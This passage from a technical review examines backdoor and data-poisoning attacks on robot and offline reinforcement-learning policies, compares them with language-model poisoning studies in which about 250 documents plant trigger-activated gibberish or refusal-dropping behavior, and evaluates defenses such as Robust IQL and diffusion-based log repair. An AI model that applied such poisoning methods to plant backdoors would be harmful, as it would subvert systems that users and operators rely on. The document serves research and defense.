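Removing the trigger at deployment worked better on the industrial arms. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues filtered suspicious background regions out of the camera image before the policy received it, and the arm completed its task in all five triggered trials. But this filter assumes the trigger is in the background, so it wouldn't remove a mark on the part the arm has to pick up.

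### Does the count or the fraction decide?

Bühler and Schutera tested only one size of clean dataset, so they leave open whether a backdoor needs a fixed fraction of the log or a fixed number of poisoned episodes. If it needs a fixed fraction, an attacker would have to contribute about 230 poisoned episodes to a collection the size of LeRobot's, according to them. If it needs a fixed number, three might be enough.

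A theorem about much simpler models shows how either answer could be right. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned record can plant a backdoor. The attacker needs to know only general facts, such as the number of records, the training method and a limit on the size of the inputs, whereas earlier proofs required knowledge of the whole training set or its exact distribution.

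The simplest case is a linear classifier that chooses between two answers, such as left and right. Training minimizes half the squared length of the weight vector plus C times the total classification loss, where C sets how much errors matter. Suppose the poisoned record uses an input that is zero in every clean record, like a camera pixel that is always black. Let r be the size of that input in the poisoned record and w the weight the classifier gives it. The only terms in the objective that contain w are

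½w² + C × max(0, 1 − wr).

No clean record appears in this expression. If r is larger than 1/√C, the minimum is at w = 1/r and the classifier fits the poisoned record completely, whether there are a hundred clean records or a billion. All the other weights are the same as without the poison, so behavior on clean inputs doesn't change. At deployment, a strong enough signal on the unused input determines the answer.

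When clean records also use the attacker's direction, however, the poisoned record has to outweigh their combined contributions. For large logs, its size must exceed roughly nτR, where n is the number of clean records, R is the size of the largest one, and τ limits how closely any clean record points in the same direction as the poisoned one. With τ = 0.1, the poisoned record would have to be about 100 times as large as the largest clean record in a log of 1,000, and about 10,000 times as large in a log of 100,000.

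The attacker still poisons only one record, but its size now grows with the log. Image brightness and joint angles have maximum values, so a real attacker might have to poison more records instead, and the fraction of poisoned records would matter again. Peinemann and colleagues found that records much smaller than the theorem requires were enough on standard datasets. They did not study whether a defender could detect these records.

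The theorem for neural networks also requires that the layers be wide, that training leave the weights close to their random starting values, and that the attacker know how sharply the network's output changes near the poisoned record. It applies only to networks without bias terms, so it doesn't cover a typical robot policy.

### The evidence from language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their fraction of the training data. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers usually do. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned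 documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although these 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

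Large models learn from fewer examples, which could have made up for the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and this made little difference either. They also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poisoned examples, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, regardless of their share of the data.

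The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they filled a large part of each training batch, the set of examples used for a single update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, so packing many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed. Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar. Each result is the median of five training runs.

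The fine-tuning experiments are less conclusive than the hundredfold range suggests, because the additional clean examples were mostly harmless requests. The number of harmful requests with a proper refusal, which counteract the backdoor most directly, always equaled the number of poisoned examples. The robot equivalent would be adding thousands of episodes of other tasks while keeping few clean episodes of the attacked task. The experiments therefore don't show that three poisoned episodes would still work among 32,000 clean episodes of the same task.

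### What may not carry over to robot and reinforcement learning logs

The poisoned fraction could matter again when the amount of training is fixed regardless of the log's size. In the language experiments, the models went through the data once, so 250 poisoned documents meant 250 exposures however much clean text there was. Engineers often train robot and offline RL policies for a fixed number of steps, drawing records from the log at random. If training makes 100,000 draws from a log of 1,000 records, 10 of them poisoned, it draws a poisoned record about 1,000 times. If the log grows to 100,000 records with the same 10 poisoned, that falls to about 10 times.

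It is therefore more plausible that a constant number of poisoned episodes is enough when training time grows with the size of the log. Many passes over a small dataset could also explain why as few as three episodes were enough to backdoor the Lego robot. An experiment could separate the effect of training time from that of dataset size by keeping three poisoned episodes and increasing the clean ones from 320 to 32,000, once with the same number of training steps and once with 100 times as many.

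The trigger may also be less distinctive in a robot's log. A made-up phrase almost never occurs in ordinary text, but objects like those on the industrial workbench can easily appear in honest demonstrations. If 1% of the delivery robot's honest runs showed an orange sticker at the junction, and the robot turned right in all of them, a log of 100 honest runs would contain one such run and a log of 100,000 would contain 1,000. The attacker would need two poisoned runs to outnumber them in the first log and 1,001 in the second. The camouflage episodes of Wang and colleagues work the same way, by adding normal behavior to triggered states.

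In offline RL, the poisoned data must also make the harmful action's estimated value higher than that of its alternatives. That estimate depends on later states as well as the false reward, and some algorithms lower it for rare actions. An attack can therefore need far more poisoned data than the 250 documents that were enough for a language model. In *CS-GBA*, even 50,000 randomly chosen records had only a weak effect.

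The behaviors differ too. Writing gibberish, changing language and dropping a refusal are simple responses that a language model can already produce. A robot carrying a parcel to the wrong room must make many correct movements in a row, and the attacker may have to demonstrate them from many starting positions.

Some language-model agents are trained on recorded traces of their work, such as the commands they ran and the pages they opened. They process text, but like robots they act in sequence, so one wrong action can affect all later ones. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions in particular situations. They leave open whether more complex behaviors need more poisoned data, and whether backdoors planted early in training survive the later safety training of a commercial model.

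## Whether conservatism toward the data protects or exposes a policy

CQL and IQL, two of the learners that backdoors disrupted in the previous section, are both conservative, meaning they keep the learned policy near the logged data. This protects a policy well when the rewards are false but the recorded behavior is mostly good, but it exposes the policy when an attacker can add behavior to the log, because the learner then treats the attacker's actions like any other logged behavior. The effect also depends on the form of conservatism and how varied the log is.

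### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained standard offline RL algorithms on logs in which they had replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. They left the recorded actions unchanged.

In one task, a simulated one-legged hopper had to move forward quickly without falling. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. On a log from a partly trained policy, cloning scored 53. An algorithm called ATAC scored 85 with the true rewards, 94 with zero rewards, 92 with random rewards and 92 with negated rewards.

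A policy optimal for the negated rewards would perform about as badly as possible, so the good behavior must have come from the rest of the log. Li and colleagues call this effect a survival instinct, an incentive to stay among recorded states and actions over the long term.

### How a penalty becomes a constraint

Pessimistic value iteration, a simple form of value pessimism, shows how this works. Like R-LSVI with a bonus, it works backward and subtracts a penalty from each value estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. In the version that Li and colleagues use, it is proportional to 1/√n for a state-action pair with n records. False rewards change the estimate but not the penalty. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) points out that a penalty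 of this kind depends only on which states and actions are in the log. (The bonus in R-LSVI also contains the contamination rate ε, but the standard algorithms discussed here have no such input.)

Li and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a small grid world, where an agent gains 1 for reaching a key and loses 1 for touching lava. A mediocre policy produced the log. Runs that touched lava stopped early, the others continued until time ran out, and an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. Pessimistic value iteration learned the same policy from all three kinds of wrong reward and reached the key each time, while a policy cloned from the same log failed.

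The learner gives the lowest possible value to anything the log doesn't contain. Running into the lava leads to a point where the recording stops, so its estimated value is low regardless of earlier rewards. An agent that stays at the key never reaches such a point.

In effect, the learner maximizes the logged reward under the constraint that it never takes a state-action pair missing from the log. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and several other algorithms approximately solve this problem if they are pessimistic enough. The constraint covers every future step of a run, which is why the clone did worse. A clone takes a logged action at each state, but some of those actions lead to states where the recording ended.

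*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts conservatism toward the data with online learning, where optimism about uncertain actions encourages a learner to explore beyond its current data.

### When staying in the data is enough

The constraint helps only if policies that stay within the log are good. Li and colleagues call this condition positive data bias. To measure it, they solve the constrained problem for each wrong reward under consideration and find the solution with the lowest true return. If that return is at most g below the best policy's, the bias is 1/g.

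The main theorem in "Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the log covers the best policy. Under that assumption, if the data has a strong positive bias, a sufficiently pessimistic learner does nearly as well as the best policy with any of the wrong rewards the theorem covers. The paper therefore calls offline RL doubly robust, since either correct rewards or a positive bias is enough.

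Such a bias can arise without anyone planning it. Supervisors stop a robot before it crashes, so bad runs are short. Hospitals let only qualified doctors treat patients, so the worst treatments never enter the records. A positive bias doesn't require expert data collectors, and expert data doesn't guarantee one. If an expert occasionally takes a very bad action, that action is in the log, and a false reward can favor it. The ten left turns in the delivery robot's original log are an example.

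Li and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the bias empirically. An engineer trains a policy with each of the three wrong rewards, finds the lowest true return among them, and divides the best achievable return by the difference between the best and the lowest. With ATAC and a best score of 100, the hopper log above has a bias of about 12, and a log from the half-cheetah, which can't fall over, has a bias of 1.7. The estimate requires testing all three policies in the real environment or a simulator.

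### Where the protection failed

The table gives scores with true rewards, then with negated rewards. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy. "Replay" logs contain everything recorded while that policy was learning, and "medium-expert" logs mix medium and expert data in equal parts. All three come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline RL datasets. PSPI is another provably pessimistic algorithm.

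| Log | Cloning | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53 | 85, 92 | 95, 89 | 57, 63 | 85, 89 | 62, 63 |
| Hopper, replay | 27 | 102, 48 | 101, 31 | 61, 4 | 80, 6 | 84, 69 |
| Walker, medium | 68 | 87, 73 | 88, 78 | 78, 53 | 81, 15 | 77, 76 |
| Walker, replay | 19 | 86, 42 | 85, 56 | 58, 0 | 74, 0 | 56, 54 |
| Walker, expert | 108 | 110, 108 | 109, 108 | 111, 108 | 108, 108 | 109, 109 |
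| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 68 | 92, 41 | 87, 42 | 95, 38 | 75, 42 | 79, 78 |

Negated rewards did almost no harm on the expert log, where every recorded behavior is good. They did much more harm on the replay logs, which contain many ways to stay upright, most of them slow. With negated rewards, four of the five learners did worse than cloning on the half-cheetah log, where bad runs last as long as good ones. The Decision Transformer changed least, perhaps because it doesn't explicitly maximize returns.

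The failures of IQL and CQL on the hopper and walker are hard to interpret. For the tests with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, since otherwise a fallen robot would count as safely inside the data. When they deleted the falls but kept the true rewards, CQL's score on the walker's medium log dropped from 81 to 2, and IQL's from 78 to 39. The deletion alone was therefore enough to cause those failures. Xu and colleagues also inverted every reward in that log but apparently kept the falls, and CQL's score dropped only from 82 to 68. On replay logs, however, their results agree with the table. Inversion cut IQL's score on the walker from 80 to 0 and CQL's on the hopper from 85 to 1.

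ATAC's and PSPI's good results also depended partly on tuning in the simulator. For each log and kind of reward, Li and colleagues chose how pessimistic each algorithm should be by testing up to four settings there. An engineer who has only a log with false rewards can't do this, so the results show that a suitable setting exists, but not that the engineer would find it.

In a second set of tests, a robot arm performed 15 tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each log contained 10 runs by a scripted policy and 100 by a noisy version of it. At inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with negated ones, compared with 58% for cloning. Negating the rewards cut IQL's success rate on the same task from 60% to 11%. At picking an object from a bin, ATAC succeeded 41% of the time with true rewards and 37% with negated ones, compared with 72% for cloning.

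These logs marked each success as a permanent end state, while failed runs timed out after 500 steps. The learner could therefore distinguish successful runs from failed ones without the rewards. Li and colleagues note that data from the original benchmark, which lacks this mark, generally has no positive bias. An attacker who could edit the end-of-run marks as well as the rewards might remove the protection.

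### When other fields are false

False rewards are a favorable case for conservatism because they don't change which states and actions are in the log. Yang and colleagues separately corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states in 30% of the transitions of three replay logs. They replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because smaller random errors had little effect. They added random noise of up to one standard deviation to the other three fields.

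The table averages their scores over the three robots. EDAC and MSG train several value networks and lower the estimates where the networks disagree.

| Learner | How it stays near the data | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states | Average loss compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Copies it | 22 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.4% |
| EDAC | Value pessimism | 1 | 77 | 15 | 1 | 68.5% |
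| MSG | Value pessimism | 2 | 38 | 20 | 7 | 61.5% |
| CQL | Value pessimism | 24 | 51 | 58 | 10 | 42.3% |
| IQL | Weighted imitation | 34 | 63 | 59 | 19 | 31.2% |

Cloning's loss of 0.4% is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Cloning does not use rewards or next states, so the half of the tests that corrupted them could not affect it, and its scores in those two columns are identical for every robot. Its score on clean data was also only about 24, because replay logs contain a lot of poor behavior, whereas IQL averaged 44 even when trained on corrupted data.

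EDAC and MSG nearly stopped working when the states or next states were false. Their penalties target actions outside the log, and the false records are inside it. In a walker test that varied the corruption rate, even a 10% rate did serious harm, except when the false field was the action. But EDAC had the highest score when the actions were noisy, so value pessimism is not worse against every kind of corruption.

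IQL did best overall, although its average score fell from about 63 on clean data to a little over half of that with false states. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also reports that significant drops remain when the states, or several fields at once, are corrupted. It proposes an optimizer that favors solutions whose loss changes little under small changes to the network's parameters, and finds that this helps IQL.

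Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with harmful changes instead of random ones. They used a model trained on clean data to push states, actions and next states toward low estimated values, and reversed the sign of rewards. Average losses rose to 46% for IQL, 67% for CQL, and about 70% for EDAC and MSG. Cloning lost 13% on average, almost all of it from altered actions, which cut its score from about 24 to 12.

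In both versions, the corrupted 30% of records were chosen at random, so the comparison doesn't show how these learners would perform if an attacker put all the false records at a few critical states.

### Value pessimism or weighted imitation

To find out why IQL resists corruption, Yang and colleagues corrupted 10% of each field and removed parts of the algorithm. When they kept IQL's value estimates but trained the policy to maximize those estimates directly, instead of imitating logged actions, the score dropped nearly to zero, far below cloning's. Removing the special loss that IQL uses to learn values did much less harm. The protection therefore comes mostly from weighted imitation, which copies only logged actions.

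IQL also has some value pessimism, since it trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate. This helped against most kinds of corruption but hurt when next states were false. False next states produce a few extreme training targets, and repeatedly taking the lower estimate pushed the values toward large negative numbers. Robust IQL, a modified version covered in the next section, addresses this.

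Weighted imitation also holds up better against attacks with chosen targets. Xu and colleagues ran their designed reward attack on one hopper log against four algorithms, and AWAC, another weighted-imitation method, did much better than the other three. In the most damaging attack by Qiu and colleagues, IQL lost far less than CQL, BCQ and BEAR. BCQ and BEAR also constrain the policy, so a constraint alone is not enough to protect it. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) describes IQL-style methods as more robust than others, but it cites earlier work for this claim and so adds little independent evidence.

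Weighted imitation gave no such advantage against the backdoors in *BAFFLE*, where IQL lost slightly more of its return than CQL did. Weighted imitation copies highly rewarded actions, and the poisoned records paired harmful actions with high rewards.

IQL's tolerance of false rewards also has limits. On AntMaze, a set of navigation tasks with very sparse rewards, Yang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the transitions. IQL averaged 49 with noisy actions but only 6 with noisy rewards and 5 with noisy states. Cloning lost only a small percentage of its score on the other robots, but both it and EDAC scored zero in every AntMaze test.

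### A guarantee for IQL and what it assumes

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much corruption can cost IQL. Compared with IQL trained on clean data, the loss from corruption is at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(Mζ/N),

plus imitation errors that usually shrink as the log grows. N is the number of transitions, R_max is the largest reward, and ζ is the cumulative corruption, including their extra term for false states and actions. M measures coverage. It limits how much more often the policy that IQL tries to imitate visits any state-action pair than the log does, both for the clean log and for the corrupted one.

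As with the earlier bounds that use ζ, the corruption term vanishes as the log grows only if ζ grows more slowly. The bound is also very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and perfect coverage (M = 1), an average corruption of 1% per record gives a bound of 2,000, although no policy can earn more than 100. The bound falls below 100 only when ζ/N is under 0.0025%.

Two of the proof's assumptions leave room for an attacker. The first is that IQL has already learned the correct optimal values despite the corrupted log. Yang and colleagues justify this for a version of IQL with a more robust loss, when the errors average to zero, but an attacker would choose errors that don't.

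Second, the extra term in ζ contains the ratio of an action's frequency in the corrupted log to its true probability. If an attacker records an action in a state where honest collectors never took it, this ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound therefore can't cover the attack to which conservatism is most vulnerable.

### Narrow and broad logs

Li and colleagues conclude that a large, diverse log can make a policy more sensitive to false rewards, contrary to the usual advice to collect data that is as exploratory as possible. The bounds in earlier sections seem to suggest the opposite, since they improve as coverage becomes more uniform. The two results are compatible because broad data provides more correct records of each state-action pair to outweigh false ones, but also contains more bad behavior that a false reward could favor. If most rewards are false, the correct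 records can no longer outweigh them.

The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that better behavior in the log also helps against other kinds of corruption. When 30% of next states were false, IQL averaged 19 on replay logs and 83 on medium-expert logs, and CQL averaged 10 and 54. The better demonstrations account for part of the difference, but they can hardly explain all of IQL's fourfold gap, because IQL scored about 63 on clean replay logs.

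A narrow log can make a learned policy worse even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studied job scheduling, where the goal is to finish all jobs as early as possible, and found an advantage in training on random schedules. It suggests that with narrow data, a conservative learner can't distinguish poor actions from unrecorded ones, so it gives low values to both. The advantage shrank or reversed when the log lacked complete trajectories or when the reward didn't match the goal. That agrees with the survival-instinct results, in which learners needed accurate rewards to make good use of varied data.

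### An attacker who can add trajectories

Xu and colleagues explain why a learner trained on a fixed log is harder to attack than one that collects its own data. An attacker can steer an online learner away from good actions so that it never observes them, whereas a fixed log still contains its good actions however the attacker changes the rewards. But conservatism toward the data makes the learner predictable, which is why their attack works without knowledge of the learner's algorithm. The damage an attack can do depends on the worst behavior the log supports, and an attacker who can add trajectories can supply that behavior.

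The difference can be large, as the delivery robot example shows. Suppose all 100 honest runs turn right at the junction and follow the same route to the delivery, ten steps in all, counting the turn, so that each step has 100 records. The learner uses pessimistic value iteration with a penalty of c/√n for a state-action pair with n records, and an infinite penalty for a pair with none. With c = 1, the penalty is 0.1 per step. The learner therefore values the right turn at 0, which is 1 for the delivery minus the ten penalties.

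The right turn is worth −1 if an attacker changes all 2,000 rewards to zero, and −2 if the attacker negates them. The robot turns right in both cases, and would do so under any finite set of false rewards, because the log contains no left turn and the penalty for turning left is infinite.

Now suppose the attacker leaves the honest records alone and adds 2% more data: two runs in which the robot turns left and goes to the loading dock, with a false reward of 1 at each of the ten steps. The penalty at each step is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the left turn is worth 10 − 7.1 = 2.9. The robot now goes to the dock every time, whereas falsifying every reward in the original log had no effect.

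Stronger pessimism makes this attack harder:

| Penalty constant c | Value of turning right | Added runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | −4 | 13 |
| 10 | −9 | 28 |
| 100 | −99 | 85 |

As c grows, the number approaches 100, the number of honest runs. The learner then does little more than follow the most common route, as a clone would, and makes almost no use of the rewards.

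A simple check that rejects any run with a total reward above 1 works better here, because an honest run can earn at most 1 and each added run reports at least 10. With this check, the attacker can claim only one false delivery per run and needs 101 runs, whatever the value of c. If the added runs report the true reward of zero, no number of them is enough when c is 1. The attack depends on controlling both the logged behavior and its reported reward, and anyone who contributes whole trajectories controls both.

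A real attacker must also keep a neural network from treating the poisoned records as out of distribution. *CS-GBA* observes that conservative learners can filter out crude poison, because they assign low values to triggers and actions far from the rest of the data. Its attack therefore makes poisoned records statistically resemble ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues similarly conclude that current offline RL algorithms are fragile when the changes stay close to the normal data distribution.

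Deleting records can also move the boundary. To make policies safer, Li and colleagues removed every transition with a safety violation from 16 logs and trained ATAC on the rest, without giving it any information about safety. It stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, but on four others, all involving driving in circles, its violations were about three to six times the limit. Someone with permission to delete records could use the same method to remove the safe route and leave only a harmful one.

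This effect can occur without an attacker. Li and colleagues warn that bias in real data may conflict with what the user wants, and that offline RL would then learn the wrong behavior even from correct rewards. Their example is social bias in records of past decisions. Relabeling those records with a fairer reward may not help much, because the learner still avoids decisions that don't appear in the log.

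## Training methods for corrupted logs and their measured results

Keeping a policy close to the log doesn't help when the log is corrupted, so researchers have also changed how policies train on it. Their methods limit the influence of extreme records, give less weight to suspicious ones, or replace them with better estimates. With 30% of records corrupted, the best of these methods recovered much of the lost performance. But the main experiments corrupted randomly chosen records and did not include attacks designed to get past the defense.

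### How Robust IQL limits one bad target

Yang and colleagues found that IQL did badly with false next states because those states produce a few extreme training targets for its value networks. Squared error lets these targets dominate the fit.

Their modified version, Robust IQL, makes three changes. The most important is to replace squared error with the Huber loss. For an error x and a threshold δ, this loss is

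x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise.

Beyond the threshold the loss grows in a straight line, so a record's pull on the estimate stops increasing.

In an earlier example, one false reward of 100 among ten left turns raised their average value from 0 to 10, so the robot turned left. With the Huber loss and δ = 1, each of the nine honest records pulls the estimate q down with force q, and the false one pulls it up with force 1, whether its reward is 100 or a million. The forces balance when 9q = 1, so q is about 0.11 and the robot turns right.

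| False rewards of 100 among ten records | Estimate with squared error | Estimate with Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 50 | Anything from 1 to 99 fits equally well |
| 6 | 60 | 99.3 |

The protection ends when half the records for that state-action pair are false, which takes only five of the log's 2,000 transitions. The Huber loss also discounts a rare genuine reward as heavily as a false one. If one left turn in ten really earned 100, the correct value would be 10, but the estimate would still be 0.11.

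The second change is to use a low quantile of three or five value estimates instead of the lower of two. If five networks estimate −40, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the minimum is −40 but the 25% quantile is 3. The estimates tend to vary more for corrupted records, so using a low quantile lowers the values of those records more, and the policy gives them less weight when it imitates the log.

The third change rescales every component of the state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Earlier researchers had found little benefit from this on clean logs, but it helped against all four kinds of corruption.

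Yang and colleagues tested the method on the D4RL replay logs used in the previous section's comparison, with the same random and adversarial corruption of 30% of transitions. They call this size of distortion scale 1, which for states and actions means up to one standard deviation. The table averages the scores over the three robots.

| False field | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
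|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 34 | 39 | 34 | 52 |
| Actions | 63 | 73 | 31 | 54 |
| Rewards | 59 | 71 | 58 | 65 |
| Next states | 19 | 58 | 9 | 54 |
| Average | 44 | 60 | 33 | 56 |

Robust IQL adds little computation, taking 9.2 seconds per training epoch instead of 8.7. But it can still fail when the distortions are larger. With adversarial changes to the actions twice as large, it scored only 8 on the walker and 24 on the hopper. On the AntMaze navigation tasks, with 20% of transitions corrupted at random, it raised the average score from 19 to 35.

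The comparison also favors Robust IQL somewhat, because its settings varied with the robot and the kind of corruption while IQL's stayed fixed. An engineer who doesn't know which field is corrupted can't tune this way. But when all four fields were corrupted at once, a single setting was the best or close to it, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Anyone who reuses the settings should check the code, because the paper describes a small δ as closer to squared error, but its formula makes it closer to absolute error.

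### Less weight where value networks disagree

CR-PEVI, covered earlier with the proven bounds, divides each record's squared error by a measure of the record's uncertainty. Ye and colleagues also built a version for neural networks, uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG), which trains ten value networks and measures the standard deviation of their estimates for each record. It multiplies the standard deviation by a tuning factor, limits the result to between 1 and 10, and divides the record's squared error by the square of that result. For example, a standard deviation of 10 and a factor of 0.5 give 5, so the record's squared error is divided by 25.

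The reported average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for plain MSG, an improvement of 104%. The average covers three robots and four kinds of corruption: random and adversarial changes to rewards and to next states. The share of corrupted records ranged from 10% to 30%, and the scale of the corruption also differed between tests, so the figure doesn't describe any single level of corruption. Because the average uses raw returns, which are much larger for the half-cheetah than for the other robots, the half-cheetah accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The improvement on the hopper was 29%.

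In tests by Yang and colleagues with 30% corruption at scale 1, weighting the records (UWMSG) raised MSG's average score from 17 to 34 under random corruption and from 14 to 20 under adversarial corruption. Unmodified IQL scored higher than both, at 44 and 33.

### Predicting actions from sequences

A Decision Transformer predicts actions from recent steps without using the Bellman equation, so a false state can't spread through a chain of value estimates, and the surrounding steps can partly make up for it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, add three defenses to it:

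- During training, the model randomly drops some of the internal features that represent each state, action and return, which discourages it from relying on any one of them.
- A record with prediction error x gets a weight of e^(−βx²). With β = 1, an error of 0.1 leaves 99% of the weight and an error of 2 leaves about 2%. The Huber loss only caps the pull of an extreme record, while this weight makes it almost disappear.
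- If a logged action or reward is unusually far from the model's prediction, training permanently replaces it with the prediction. The method does not correct states.

Overwriting a record is riskier than giving it less weight, because if the model has not yet learned an unusual but correct action, overwriting may erase the only evidence for that action.

They tested this Robust Decision Transformer on small logs, again with 30% corruption at scale 1. Of the nine tasks, three used the three robots with a tenth of the usual trajectories, three used a robot hand with a hundredth of the usual trajectories, and three were kitchen tasks. The scores below are averages over the tasks and over corruption of states, actions and rewards.

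| Learner | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 31 | 26 |
| Robust IQL | 29 | 30 |
| Decision Transformer | 45 | 42 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 58 | 54 |

UWMSG scored only 3.5 under random corruption. Robust IQL scored slightly lower than cloning there, although it had scored 60 to the plain Decision Transformer's 46 on the full replay logs.

The size of the log is one reason for the reversal, and the way the log stores states may be another. Yang and colleagues corrupted a transition's state and next state separately. Xu, Yang and colleagues store each run as one sequence, so a corrupted state is also the previous step's next state, as it would be after a sensor fault. Robust IQL made its largest gains when only the next state was corrupted, which can't happen in a log that stores each state once.

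### Rebuilding corrupted records

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, repair the log before any policy trains on it, and they can repair states too. They use diffusion models, which learn to recover data after someone adds artificial noise to it. An ordinary diffusion model trained on a partly corrupted log would learn to reproduce the corruption, so ADG works in four steps:

1. Add enough artificial noise to the whole log to make clean and corrupted records hard to tell apart, and train a first model to remove it.
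2. Use this model to estimate how much noise each original record contains, given the steps around it, and flag records above a threshold.
3. Train a second model on the records that were not flagged.
4. Use the second model to rebuild the flagged records, then train any offline RL algorithm on the repaired log.

The table shows average scores before and after this repair, with 30% corruption at scale 1. The 12 tasks are the nine from the previous table plus the three robots with their full logs.

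| Learner | Random, states | Random, states, actions and rewards | Adversarial, states | Adversarial, states, actions and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 11, then 15 | 1, then 10 | 12, then 14 | 1, then 10 |
| IQL | 25, then 37 | 19, then 34 | 32, then 38 | 34, then 42 |
| Robust IQL | 25, then 40 | 23, then 37 | 31, then 39 | 28, then 39 |
| Decision Transformer | 45, then 58 | 33, then 41 | 46, then 60 | 48, then 54 |
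| Robust Decision Transformer | 52, then 58 | 52, then 56 | 51, then 58 | 42, then 49 |

Repairing the logs raised every average. The plain Decision Transformer then did at least as well as the robust one in three of the four columns, so repair can make a specialized learner unnecessary.

Deleting corrupted records is simpler than rebuilding them, but Liu, Yang and colleagues found that it often didn't fully restore performance, especially with small logs. This was true even when they deleted exactly the corrupted records, which a real user couldn't do. The sequence models failed because the deletions left gaps in the runs. For the other algorithms, rebuilding did about as well as this perfect deletion.

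The threshold in the second step ranges from 0 to 1, and values of 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in a test on the walker. A threshold of 0.05 left too little data to train the second model, and 0.5 probably let too much corruption through.

### Repair through practice

A policy trained on a corrupted log can also improve through practice, if its owner lets it act. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* studies practice whose records are also corrupted. Random errors at scale 1 affect 30% of the original log and half of the practice runs. The robot receives the true state while it acts, and the system introduces the errors when it stores the data.

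The method, RPEX, builds on an earlier one, policy expansion (PEX), which freezes the original policy and trains a second one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the action with the higher estimated value is more likely to be chosen. Corruption spreads some of the original policy's probability over many bad actions. This does little harm when the policy always takes its most likely action, but it wastes practice time on the bad ones.

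RPEX therefore adds a term proportional to (Q − V)/π(a|s) to each proposal's score. Q is the estimated value of the action, V is the estimated value of the state, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to the action. If Q is 0.5 below V, the ratio is −1 for an action with probability 0.5 and −50 for one with probability 0.01. This makes bad actions that the policy rarely takes even rarer. RPEX caps positive ratios so that they don't dominate the choice of action.

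On the three replay logs, Robust IQL started practice with an average score of 58. Continuing to train it in the ordinary way lowered the score to 55, while PEX raised it to 67 and RPEX to 75. The benefit depended on the false field:

| False field | Before practice | After practice with RPEX |
|---|---|---|
| States | 43 | 42 |
| Actions | 68 | 103 |
| Rewards | 66 | 92 |
| Next states | 56 | 64 |

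Practice made up for false actions and rewards but not for false states. It also requires a possibly subverted policy to act in the real world, which offline learning is often meant to avoid.

### Independent reruns and newer methods

The papers that introduced UWMSG, Robust IQL, the Robust Decision Transformer and ADG share authors, so reruns by other groups are valuable. Before the practice phase, the RPEX experiments trained IQL and Robust IQL on logs with the same rate and scale of random corruption that Yang and colleagues used. IQL averaged 45 and Robust IQL 58, close to the original 44 and 60. Most of the difference between the two methods came from false next states, where IQL scored 18 and Robust IQL 56. Over the other three fields, IQL averaged 53 and Robust IQL 59.

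*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reran IQL and Robust IQL with 30% corruption of either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards, leaving the next states intact. Under random corruption the two scored almost the same, with 34.5 for IQL and 34.0 for Robust IQL. Under adversarial corruption Robust IQL scored 38 and IQL scored 22. Together, the reruns support a large gain from Robust IQL against false next states and adversarial changes, but little gain against random errors in states, actions or rewards.

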